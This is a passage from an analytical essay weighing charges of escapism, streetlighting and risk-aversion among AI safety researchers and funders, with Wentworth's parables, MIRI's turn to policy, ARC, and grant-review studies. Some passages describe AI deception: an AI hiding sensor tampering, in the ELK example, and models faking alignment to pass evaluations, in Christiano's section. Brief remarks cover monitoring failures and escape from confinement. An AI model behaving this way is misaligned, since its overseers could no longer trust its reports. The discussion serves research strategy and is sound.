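which is worse than the 0 that each player gets if neither builds. If the other player is building anyway, then building brings −1 − ½(10) = −6 and holding back brings −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, and if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break it. With the same payoffs but a different chance of disaster, building is always the better choice only when that chance is below 45%, and it is never the better choice when the chance is above 90%. Grace made the payoffs up, so these thresholds say little about real countries. But they do show that someone who expects a disaster can't rule out a treaty just by calling the situation an arms race.

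She also points out that the world has held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human cloning, over worries about safety or ethics. Cloning is the more useful example, since countries have mostly refrained from it without an explicit agreement.

One better reason for treating the two kinds of long shot differently is that a failed campaign can do damage, whereas a failed theorem only takes up some years of its author's time. Grace quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected an attempt to slow AI through regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. She replies that many AI researchers fear a catastrophe themselves and might welcome caution, and that campaigners outside the safety community could do the work without damaging its friendships. Her first reply is plausible for individual researchers but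 less so for companies, which stand to lose money.

A reader of Alfour's essay gave a different reason for holding back. The reader thinks stopping AI would require governments to control hardware and software, and perhaps to intrude on people's privacy, and finds it hard to campaign for that while distrusting what governments already do with technology. This objection is political, and the reader has thought about politics more than the charge of escapism implies.

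It is also unclear whether the same people held both standards. Grace describes what a community seemed to say, and the members who thought mathematics worth a try may not have been the ones who called politics hopeless. She reports that people tended to move towards her view after arguing with her. If they had been protecting a conclusion, we would expect them to have found new objections instead. If her impression is accurate, many of them had never considered the question, perhaps because nobody around them had.

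She does suspect worse motives in some cases. People dislike projects that bring them into conflict with others. Some hope AI will arrive soon enough to extend their own lives, and some admire what technology has done and find it painful to side with its opponents. Working out how to build a mind from mathematics is also so interesting that it is hard to feel one shouldn't. A beautiful problem makes it easier not to notice what one is avoiding, so this last motive connects the charge of escapism with the one about elegance.

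### Researchers who already talk about governance

In another discussion, a technical researcher answered a similar accusation by denying that it describes many people. He said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competition between companies "all the time these days", and he listed prominent researchers, funders and career advisers who reject the idea that solving alignment is enough. His accuser replied that actions matter more than words, and that most people who work on interpretability, deception and the supervision of advanced AI act as if solving alignment were enough. The researcher called this circular, because defining the community as the people who do technical work guarantees the finding that its members do technical work.

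He also argued that the technical work is necessary. If the world ever builds superintelligence, someone must work out how to do it safely, and someone else must make sure that developers follow the method. He compared this to research on dangerous viruses, where some laboratories don't use the best containment equipment, but inventing it still wasn't a waste of time.

This answers people who think that alignment research is useless, but it is a weaker reply to Alfour. He says that people in AI safety usually nod when he explains his plan and then tell him about their own project. People can agree with their colleagues about governance and never mention it to a politician. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), who works in AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area, writes that conversations there about competition between AI companies tend to end with someone saying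 that more regulation is needed, as if nobody present could affect what Congress passes.

Another researcher in the same discussion is harder to accuse of escapism. They do technical work because they have a comparative advantage in it, but they give almost all of their donations to AI governance. They may still dread meeting politicians, but since they fund governance work, they have evidently not persuaded themselves that politics is pointless.

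### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that people who cooperate achieve most if each does what they are relatively best at, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a year of Ruth's research would produce 6 units of safety and a year of her lobbying 3, while a year of Tom's research would produce 1 and a year of his lobbying 2. Ruth is the better lobbyist, but they produce 8 units if she does research and he lobbies, and only 4 if they swap.

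A commenter on Alfour's essay made the same case without numbers, arguing that a good physicist entering the field should probably go into interpretability, a good economist should study what AI will do to the economy, and people who speak well should talk to politicians. The commenter added that researchers make lobbyists' job easier, because lobbyists can point to what researchers tried and how it failed. If nobody had tried to make AI safe, companies could tell lawmakers that there was plenty left to try.

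The conclusion changes if lobbyists are scarce, and they are. ControlAI's British team has about three people, while Arb Research estimates that 500 or more work on trained models. If this scarcity makes an additional year of lobbying three times as valuable, Ruth's lobbying is worth 9 and Tom's 6, and both should lobby. Comparative advantage can therefore excuse many individual researchers from lobbying, but it can't show that the field has divided its people well.

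It also requires researchers to know how good they would be at lobbying, and most have never tried it. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes an encouraging case ("xrisk" means existential risk). Samuel, who wrote it, was a senior safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's group, where he worked on proposals around the Scientist AI moonshot. He now leads ControlAI's work in Canada. Between July 2025 and November 2026 he briefed more than 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal lawmakers, and over 40 now publicly support the campaign's statement. He is only one person, and researchers who tried lobbying and were bad at it are less likely to write about it.

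Technical knowledge may even be an advantage in politics. According to ethanelasky, congressional staff who work on AI bills want to hear from safety researchers, especially current and former employees of AI companies, and don't know whom else to trust. Some of the questions require technical expertise. Congress is considering proposals to license independent evaluators, and ethanelasky heard of draft conditions that might exclude some of the most experienced ones, for instance by requiring evaluators to be for-profit. Learning what a bill does and discussing it with a local representative's staff takes several hours. ethanelasky thinks this is an excellent use of time for people who are good at talking to others, and probably a poorer one for those who struggle to communicate outside the technology world.

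So Ruth's comparative advantage may justify keeping her job, but it hardly justifies never calling her representative. If she is well suited to the call and still doesn't make it, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation.

*The Wrong Person*, an essay on a personal website, treats the thought "I know nothing about politics" as a likely excuse. It accepts that comparative advantage exists but suspects that such thoughts usually come from laziness, unfounded self-doubt or reluctance. Its list of excuses also includes inexperience with deep learning and not being a seasoned researcher. Such excuses can therefore keep people out of technical work too, and campaigners could be using them to avoid mathematics.

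### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was for many years the main home of agent foundations research. If its leaders were using mathematics to escape politics, we would expect them to have kept finding reasons to continue, or to have moved to another technical project when it disappointed them.

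At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the mathematical research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It did not immediately turn to politics instead, and in 2022 Yudkowsky was still arguing that the problem was not mainly political. He said that if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace quotes this passage and finds the argument too hasty, because even a year or two would give researchers more time and public opinion a chance to change.

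In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the institute would now probably put policy and communication ahead of research, and that it would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. His two main reasons were that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that policymakers and the public had begun to discuss extinction more seriously since the release of ChatGPT, which made government action more likely. MIRI has since drafted a treaty.

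This counts against the simplest version of the charge, because the organisation most closely identified with beautiful mathematics gave it lower priority than the political work its members had supposedly been avoiding. The new policy was also fairly consistent with the old arguments. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that restraint by powerful actors would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. A worldwide halt was therefore the exception he had already named, and the main change was in how achievable it looked.

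A critic can still point out that MIRI took three years after giving up on its main research programme to make politics a priority, and did so once extinction had become a respectable subject. The chance of success had risen, as Bourgon said, but raising the subject had also become less embarrassing. Someone weighing the odds fairly and someone afraid of looking foolish would both have moved in about 2023. Private estimates from before ChatGPT might separate the two explanations, if they showed whether MIRI's staff had looked into what a political campaign could achieve or had dismissed it without looking.

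An institute can also change its work by changing its staff, even if no one changes their mind about what they want to do. MIRI hired people for policy and communication, and in 2024 it parted ways with its agent-foundations team. A mathematician who leaves an institute when it turns to politics may be escaping from politics, or may think a few people should keep working on the theory in case politicians do gain more time for it.

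## The charge that mainstream researchers avoid the hard problems

Theorists, in turn, accuse mainstream researchers of avoidance. In December 2024 John Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that he had spent several years hoping the field would agree on its methods and then progress much faster. He had given up that hope because most AI safety researchers and activists seemed to him to be streetlighting, or working where progress is easy.

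Wentworth takes it as given that mainstream researchers avoid the hard problems, because nearly everyone has a reason why their own work is an exception and answering them all would take hundreds of pages. He apologises to the researchers for speculating about how they are "being stupid internally". Someone who thinks the field is doing well will find little in his argument to change their mind, and he could be right about how people choose problems even if they have chosen good ones.

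### Alice, Bob and their funders

Wentworth's example of a hard problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where founder Paul Christiano has done theoretical work. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that people monitor through a camera. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people see nothing wrong. ELK is the problem of training the AI to report what it knows. This is hard because an AI that reports what people would conclude from the camera would score just as well in training.

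In Wentworth's story of two newcomers, Alice gives up on the hard problem, ELK, while Bob keeps working on an easier one, debate between AI systems. Wentworth adds that Alice might instead keep trying until she burns out or her funders notice that she has produced nothing. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can't easily tell how much either project improves humanity's chances.

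Suppose 50 newcomers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. At each grant renewal, 60% of those working on hard problems continue, compared with 90% of those working on easy ones. After four renewals, about 6 people still work on hard problems and 33 on easy ones. About five in six of the remaining researchers then work on easy problems, even if nobody reasoned badly and regardless of which problems matter more.

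Some commenters recognised the pressure. One had tried the hard version of the problem several times, working alone and without funding for months each time, and had burned out every time. A junior researcher had spent too long turning out papers, and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. The second case is closer to an incentive effect than a selection effect, because the researcher stayed in the field but did different work.

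Commenters also suggested remedies that don't require anyone to think more clearly. Researchers could publish their failures, so that newcomers don't hear only about the projects that worked. One person involved with MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, wanted to let some participants explore for a year or two without worrying about six-month grants. A funder could support this without judging whether a particular researcher's choice of agenda rests on self-deception.

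A field can also leave hard problems without anyone flinching from them. A theorist MIRI used to fund thinks that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that anything like its approach was doomed. Newcomers who believed this would never have started on agent foundations, so they would not appear among the people who tried it and left.

### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth doubts that selection is the whole explanation, because he sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems too. Carol, his third character, also starts on ELK. She notices that if something can tamper with the sensors, people may be unable to detect a failure, so engineers could not use their usual method of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. For a moment she wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Wentworth considers this her first thought about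 the real problem. But she can't see where to start, and within seconds she returns to something easier.

Carol justifies her choice of work afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version will still help, or that her work only needs to make near-term AI safe enough to solve the harder problems. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether her work helps to align superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful. This sounds more like ordinary conformity, which could happen even if she had never got stuck on the hard problems.

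Wentworth expects Carol to replace each refuted reason with another. That would be weak evidence of a flinch, because a person with several good reasons would do the same. It is also hard to see what Carol could say that would count in her favour.

One could check the selection model by following people's careers. The flinching model concerns a few seconds of private thought, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. Wentworth mentions a workshop on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players can rearrange the rules. Participants tried to solve levels on the first attempt, and he reports that they very reliably introduced an assumption and called the level impossible without it. This is some evidence that people give up too early. But every level of the game has a solution, so a player who calls one impossible is wrong, whereas a researcher who says that ELK can't be solved without further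 assumptions may be right.

One commenter asked whether the flinch happens at all, since people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another insisted that it does, recalling that five years earlier people said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. But people who say this are knowingly giving up on the real problems in response to incentives, and their candour is poor evidence that anyone else is fooling themselves.

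A third commenter, who teaches people how to think about difficult problems, sometimes tries to give students Carol's experience deliberately. They usually go quiet, and the real thinking seems to happen then. Having a teacher present and not needing to renew a grant may help them. Still, their response suggests that people who run into a blank wall don't always turn away from the problem.

If flinching occurs, it might show in what people believe about other projects. One commenter imagined someone so attached to confining a powerful AI to a sealed computer that they refuse to accept that an AI could be far better than people at hacking or persuasion. This person then fails to see the flaw in releasing AI systems in stages and recalling any that misbehave, because that plan also depends on the AI being unable to resist. We could look for this blind spot by asking Carol to judge projects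 in which she has no stake. If she chose easy problems only because she could make progress on them, we would have no reason to expect that blind spot in her judgments.

### Whether the keys could be under the lamp

One of Wentworth's readers had always sympathised with the drunk in the parable, who at least has a chance of finding his keys if they are in the light. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where a search would find them 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, where a search would find them 5% of the time. Searching under the lamp then succeeds 18% of the time and searching the park 4%. The drunk can't justify his search this way because he knows he lost his keys in the park, but prosaic researchers don't agree that they know they are looking in the wrong place.

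Once hundreds of researchers are working on the more tractable problems, one more will probably add little. A commenter who valued prosaic alignment work gave this as a reason for the next researcher to work on theory. This is a good argument for funding theorists, but it doesn't explain why the other researchers chose the tractable problems.

Another commenter compared Wentworth with researchers who used to insist that neural networks learned only the surface of language, so making them bigger was no progress towards real intelligence. Bigger networks turned out to be a major advance. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a story about unicorns, it was unclear whether this was a step towards AGI or a novelty. Work on an easy alignment problem could likewise turn out to be the first step in solving a hard one.

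Wentworth accepted that progress can be indirect, but proposed testing whether the work will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem and AI has changed in ways nobody can yet predict. He thought prosaic alignment fails this test. He also said that every field produces plenty of bad research, but he worried that in alignment the bad research was the most popular. The commenter replied that the same had been true of AI research, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale when it came out. A field can therefore advance while most of its members admire the wrong work, but this also means that the popularity of prosaic alignment is not a good reason to trust it.

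The two came closer to agreeing on interpretability. Wentworth doesn't usually count it as prosaic, although it studies current models, and he said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This narrows his charge considerably. Interpretability had plenty of tangible results and was popular enough for another commenter to complain that too many junior researchers were doing it, yet it had not drawn people away from what Wentworth thinks matters.

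A commenter with hopes for both ELK and debate thought Wentworth was massively overconfident about Alice and Bob. The usual theoretical objections to debate show how it could fail in the worst case, where everything that might go wrong does. A strong enough theorem could rule out a whole class of methods, but nobody has proved one here, and a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work. The commenter promised to drop both research directions if theory ruled out the patchwork too, whereas Carol never says what would change her mind.

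Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One commenter pointed out that the lists Wentworth links to all differ, and that Christiano once wrote a 27-point list of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most people must then be wrong about where the difficulty lies, and someone who refuses to give up on a problem may spend years on the wrong one. The commenter guessed that persisting with the wrong problem had been about as large a problem in alignment as streetlighting. If so, Alice may have been right to leave ELK even if someone else should have stayed.

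### Physicists to the rescue

Wentworth blames recruitment for the flinching. He thinks that most newcomers come through university effective altruism clubs, which attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and that these students lack the skill to see how to start on the hard problems. In his experience, physicists tend to see a way to start immediately. He also points to ILIAD, a theory conference whose participants mostly did not seem to flinch. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, and says he cares about skill level rather than credentials. He told one commenter that people usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand, so it helps to know a lot of applied mathematics.

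Figures from MATS, one of the programmes in which Wentworth imagines Alice and Bob, don't fit his account of recruitment. Only about a fifth of the participants in its last four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, AI safety student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites. Other programmes may differ, but these figures make it less likely that student clubs are the main problem.

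Seeing a way to start on a problem also doesn't guarantee progress on it. One commenter asked whether physics postdocs make progress on the core problems or just stare at them for longer, and whether anything had come out of ILIAD in the months since. Wentworth says that many of its participants were making progress. But Bob feels that he is making progress too, and Wentworth's complaint is that Bob is wrong. To prefer the physicists, we need a way to distinguish their progress from Bob's without assuming that Wentworth is right about which problems matter.

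An organiser of ILIAD, who also favours theory, answered with a parody. In it, a physicist called John has to keep telling himself that only physicists do real work, and he writes a post-mortem of the field that may serve to excuse his own programme's lack of evidence. The parody follows Wentworth's parable of a company chief who adopts the views of whichever adviser lets him carry on as before. The criticism is fair, because a diagnosis that the field needs more people with its author's skills is suspiciously convenient, but it doesn't show that physicists would fail. The organiser's more serious worry was that dismissing so much good work would make it harder to win support for theory.

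Tsvibt, who defended curiosity as a guide to research, was less hopeful than Wentworth about everyone's chances. In late 2025, Tsvibt warned newcomers that there is no established way of doing real alignment research and that they would have to find their own path. In the discussion that followed, Tsvibt compared the task to reaching the Moon from ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current research is like making nicer sketches of the Moon, while agent foundations is like mathematicians playing around, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. If this is right, newcomers can miss the hard problems just by copying established researchers. Tsvibt also thought that research that makes the dangers clearer to other people might be more valuable at present than real alignment research, because it could help slow AI down.

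### Who was working on alignment in 2026

In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett repeated the charge in *PSA* without speculating about motives. They wrote that almost nobody was directly working on aligning superintelligence, after talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety community was. As exceptions they listed ARC, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They classed much other safety work, including evaluations, policy and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, as indirect. They soon added "directly" to the title because they considered the original unnecessarily provocative. They also said that they were not necessarily accusing anyone of a mistake and that neither of them worked on alignment.

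Their list included some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, which is Bob's subject and Wentworth's example of an easy problem. One commenter on *PSA* asked why debate should count if other prosaic work did not, since debate won't work on arbitrarily capable AI either. People who want to count the researchers working on the real problem evidently don't agree on which work qualifies.

Another commenter attributed the shortage of theory to the way AI has developed. Five years earlier, many people assumed that building AGI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, and hoped that the same understanding would show how to control it. Companies then built very capable systems largely by trial and error, so it became hard to see where the theory would fit. This would explain why researchers moved to experiments, even if none of them were avoiding the hard problems. It doesn't show that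 trial and error will be enough for superintelligence, where we may get only one try. Someone else in the *PSA* discussion observed that people learned to preserve food in cans without knowing about germs, but that without germ theory you might not think of boiling the can on your first try.

In a long reply to *PSA*, Christiano estimated that a few hundred people were working directly on alignment. He included research on how to supervise AI at tasks that people find hard to judge, how models generalise from their training, and what happens inside them. He said that if asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study them. He knew the standard arguments that incremental work has nothing to do with superhuman AI and found them unpersuasive. He also said that machine-learning researchers,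 policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work.

He soon acted on the second of these opinions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was leading the centre again, and gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He argues that they could all fail together. Training may produce models that behave well only to avoid penalties, however researchers adjust it. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out. Detecting a misaligned model is of limited use if nobody knows how to correct it. If existing methods do break down, he expects that a delay would last months or years, not decades, and he wants to have another approach ready.

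ARC is trying to explain how a trained network produces its behaviour, precisely enough to predict what it will do in new situations, and to use those predictions to improve its training. Christiano gives this about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also expects that if the approach is going to fail, researchers could find out within 6 to 12 months, which would spare them years of work on it.

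Even so, Christiano thinks that the large majority of alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but developers might still lose control by applying them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

Christiano's position doesn't fit the flinching model well. Carol turns away from a problem that ARC posed, and Christiano has chosen to lead an attempt to solve the core difficulties. Yet he agrees with her that easier work can make useful progress, so agreeing with Carol is not a reliable sign of having flinched. Christiano was recruiting for ARC when he wrote that foundational work was undervalued, so he had an interest in saying so, but his defence of other people's incremental work doesn't obviously serve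 that interest.

The remaining dispute is largely about what researchers can learn from models that seem to behave well. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Bob could reasonably call this progress. But Christiano points out that an AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Its scores would be as uninformative as the camera's picture, which looks the same whether or not the diamond is there.

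## The charge of status-quo bias and dislike of long odds

A funder who turns down a long shot like ARC's project may have a better use for the money, or may just dislike paying for something that will probably fail. Supporters of moonshot agendas often suspect the second reason. They also suspect that prosaic alignment gets the benefit of the doubt because most of the field already works on it.

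Status-quo bias and dislike of long odds are different biases, and they can favour opposite sides. When most AI safety work was theoretical, status-quo bias would have favoured the theorists, but someone who dislikes long odds would have been wary of them even then.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status-quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. It cites a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with more reliable service chose what they already had, and only 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% chose their own service and only 6% chose the first group's.

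Studies like this suggest that the bias is common, but they can't show whether a particular person has it. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a test for particular arguments. Many people expect that a safe medical treatment that made people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord expect that most of them would also say no if asked whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Someone who gives both answers must think that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one. The person therefore needs to explain why we are, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status-quo bias.

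Suppose a funder spends 10% of its alignment budget on moonshots. One trustee opposes raising this to 15% because most moonshots fail, and opposes cutting it to 5% because the field should keep its options open. Both reasons would be just as sensible if the share were 5% or 20%, so they don't explain why 10% is about right. If she can't give a more specific reason, she may favour 10% because it was last year's figure.

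She could give several good answers, the best being that the funder has compared its applicants and that its last dollar on moonshots does about as much good as its last dollar on prosaic work. Giving this answer also commits her to changing the share if the funder receives better moonshot proposals.

Bostrom and Ord discuss other answers to the charge of status-quo bias that work in some cases. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have corrected it otherwise. A funder's budget might be well adjusted too, if the funder had changed it for years in response to results. But moonshots produce few results to respond to, and the share of the budget for moonshots that suited the AI of 2020 may not suit the AI of 2026.

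Another possible answer is that change is disruptive. The United States might be right to keep its units of measurement even if metric ones are better. Similarly, a sudden increase in moonshot funding might go to weak applicants, because good ones take years to train. This is a reason to raise the share slowly. Bostrom and Ord also point out that people easily exaggerate disruption that would happen only once.

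The trustee could also answer that a change is risky, for example because some theoretical work might help companies build more powerful AI. Bostrom and Ord accept this answer only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the results could also be better than expected.

They also propose a double reversal test, which accounts for drawbacks and risks like these. In their example, a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical disappears. It would be absurd to put it back to stop people from becoming cleverer, which suggests that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

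To apply this to funding, suppose that another donor stops supporting moonshots, and the trustee agrees to raise her funder's share from 10% to 15% to keep the projects going. If she would keep it at 15% even after the donor returned, she has little reason to oppose 15% today. But she might prefer to go back to 10%, which would not be absurd, because the money could pay for something else. The double test is therefore weaker for budgets than for intelligence.

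The reversal test has other limits here. Someone who thinks moonshots get too much money passes it, because they would welcome a cut. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who complained about "blue-sky theory", may well be in this position. The test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord note, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Rejecting both a 0% and a 60% share for moonshots is therefore not a sign of bias. A research budget is also more like economic policy than like altering human beings, and Bostrom and Ord say the test may change fewer minds about economic policy, perhaps because people have more experience of it and are less biased about it.

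### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, argued for taking long odds under the name "hits-based giving". He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths, and the other would have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieve nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally good. He was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough.

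Karnofsky expected a few enormous successes to account for much of the good that philanthropy does, as they do for venture capitalists' profits. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for a long list of failures. But Karnofsky chose these examples because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such hits happen. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposed to measure the rate.

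Karnofsky also rejected several rules that cautious funders follow. A hits-based funder doesn't require strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that already has both will probably find money elsewhere. It looks for a well-informed person who is excited about a project that few others appreciate, and questions that person closely about how the project could fail. Karnofsky admitted that such a funder will often look overconfident and poorly informed, and will sometimes be both. It is therefore hard to tell a funder that takes good risks from one that is fooling itself, since the two may make similar grants and give similar reasons.

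Someone who prefers a prosaic project to a moonshot may simply expect more from it, and may have nothing against long odds. Suppose a moonshot has a 2% chance of cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 15 percentage points, and a prosaic project that costs the same has a 60% chance of cutting it by 1 point. On average, the moonshot cuts the risk by 0.3 points and the prosaic project by 0.6. If the prosaic project could cut the risk by only 0.25 points, its average would be 0.15 and the moonshot would be the better choice.

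### Ten agendas with a 2% chance

A funder can spread its money over many moonshots. Suppose there are ten, each with a 2% chance of success, and that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. Each has a 98% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. This is a much more attractive prospect than any one of the ten.

It also gives funders more reason than researchers to tolerate long odds. Ruth, the invented researcher, could work on only one of the ten agendas, and she would have a 98% chance of spending years on something that didn't work. With debts to pay, she could reasonably refuse, but her funder couldn't refuse on the same grounds.

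However, the calculation depends on the agendas being independent, and alignment agendas often share assumptions. Several might need AI progress to slow down, or companies to adopt a method that costs them money. Suppose all ten need a slowdown, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that each would then have a 20% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now

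0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.09,

or half of what it was. In the extreme case, all ten succeed or fail together, and the funder has a 2% chance however many of them it supports.

The average number of successes is 0.2 in all three cases. But when agendas share an assumption, their successes tend to come together, and a second solution to alignment is worth much less than the first. A funder should therefore look for moonshots that would fail for different reasons. Scientist AI, for example, depends heavily on the industry's cooperation, while Vanessa Kosoy's agenda depends more on having enough time.

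The 2% is also invented. If the true figure is 0.2%, the chance that at least one of ten independent agendas succeeds falls from 18% to 2%. All ten would probably fail in either case, so a funder who watched them fail would learn almost nothing about which figure was right. The estimates often come from the people who want to do the work, and *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives overconfidence as one possible reason why researchers propose projects whose benefits don't justify the risk. A funder who refuses to act on such estimates may distrust them rather than dislike risk.

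### How grant reviewers score novel proposals

If scientists who review grants tend to mark down unusual ideas, it is more plausible that people who judge alignment agendas do so too. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether grant reviewers do this in an experiment at an American medical school. They invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. They then recruited 142 researchers from the school, who each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought.

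Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a large database of published research. A librarian chose the keywords from a standard medical list. After the researchers adjusted for the proposal's topic and format and the author's record, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

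This effect is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues randomised who reviewed which proposal, but they couldn't randomise how novel a proposal was. The result comes from only 689 of the scores, because they lacked information about authors from outside the university. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, small enough to be due to chance. They argue that the adjustments make the comparison fairer, and that reviewers probably misunderstand ideas far from what they know, but they acknowledge that very novel ideas may really be worse on average.

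The random assignment provides better evidence about expertise. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. This complicates the charge against mainstream researchers. If alignment is similar, theorists may be the harshest judges of other theorists' proposals, and an outsider on the panel might help.

Other studies support the idea that reviewers dislike risk. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), researchers have found that the European Research Council penalized risky proposals and that a Swiss funder penalized scientists with novel work. In an experiment with made-up review comments, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did.

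Azoulay and Greenblatt studied a much larger sample of over 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015, and asked whether scientists who took more risks were less likely to have their grants renewed. One of their measures of risk was whether the work led to either great successes or complete failures. On this measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points below that of the safest tenth. On the other measures, the gap ranged from 4 to 11 points.

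The NIH may have demanded too much of risky projects. Among the grants it renewed, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often than papers from the safer ones, as we would expect if only the best risky projects had met its standard. More novel grants, however, had higher renewal rates, which seems to conflict with the result from the medical school. Azoulay and Greenblatt explain that novelty and risk are different, since a new idea can be easy to carry out and a familiar one can be very likely to fail. Likewise, an unfamiliar alignment agenda is not necessarily a moonshot, and a reviewer may dislike unfamiliar agendas but not moonshots, or the reverse.

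*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of conservatism at 49 scientific journals, although one member of the team had also worked on the medical school experiment. The team measured novelty by how unusual a manuscript's combination of cited journals was. Editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. However, journals judge finished work, while moonshot researchers usually have to ask for money before they have anything to show.

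Scientists may also like risk more than their institutions do. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed experienced biomedical researchers summaries of real projects with invented review scores, and asked which they would fund. The researchers would accept a slightly lower average score for a project whose reviewers disagreed. Those closest to the subject liked such projects most, although such people also gave the lowest scores at the medical school. But when the budget shrank, the participants cut the divisive projects first, and when it grew they didn't noticeably add more of them. They had no money or reputation of their own at stake, so they may have been bolder than they would be on a real panel.

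Some funders let a single reviewer override the rest of the panel with a "golden ticket", which is close to Karnofsky's idea of trusting one well-informed enthusiast. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer later ranked about as high in citations as papers drawn by lottery, while those with the highest average scores ranked nearly 8 percentile points higher. So one reviewer's enthusiasm seems to be a poor guide to which rejected papers will be cited. But Wang compared average citation ranks, which would barely change with the rare, enormous success that a hits-based funder is looking for.

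These studies make it plausible that some alignment funders are too wary of long odds. But none of them examined alignment research, and their results conflict too much for the charge to rest on a general rule that experts reject new ideas.

### Bias in favour of long shots

People can also like long odds too much. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to describe how people choose between risks, people often give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy lottery tickets. In an experiment the two published in 1979, 72% of participants preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, although both options are worth the same on average. In a formula that Kahneman and Tversky later fitted to people's choices, a 2% chance of a gain has a weight of about 8%.

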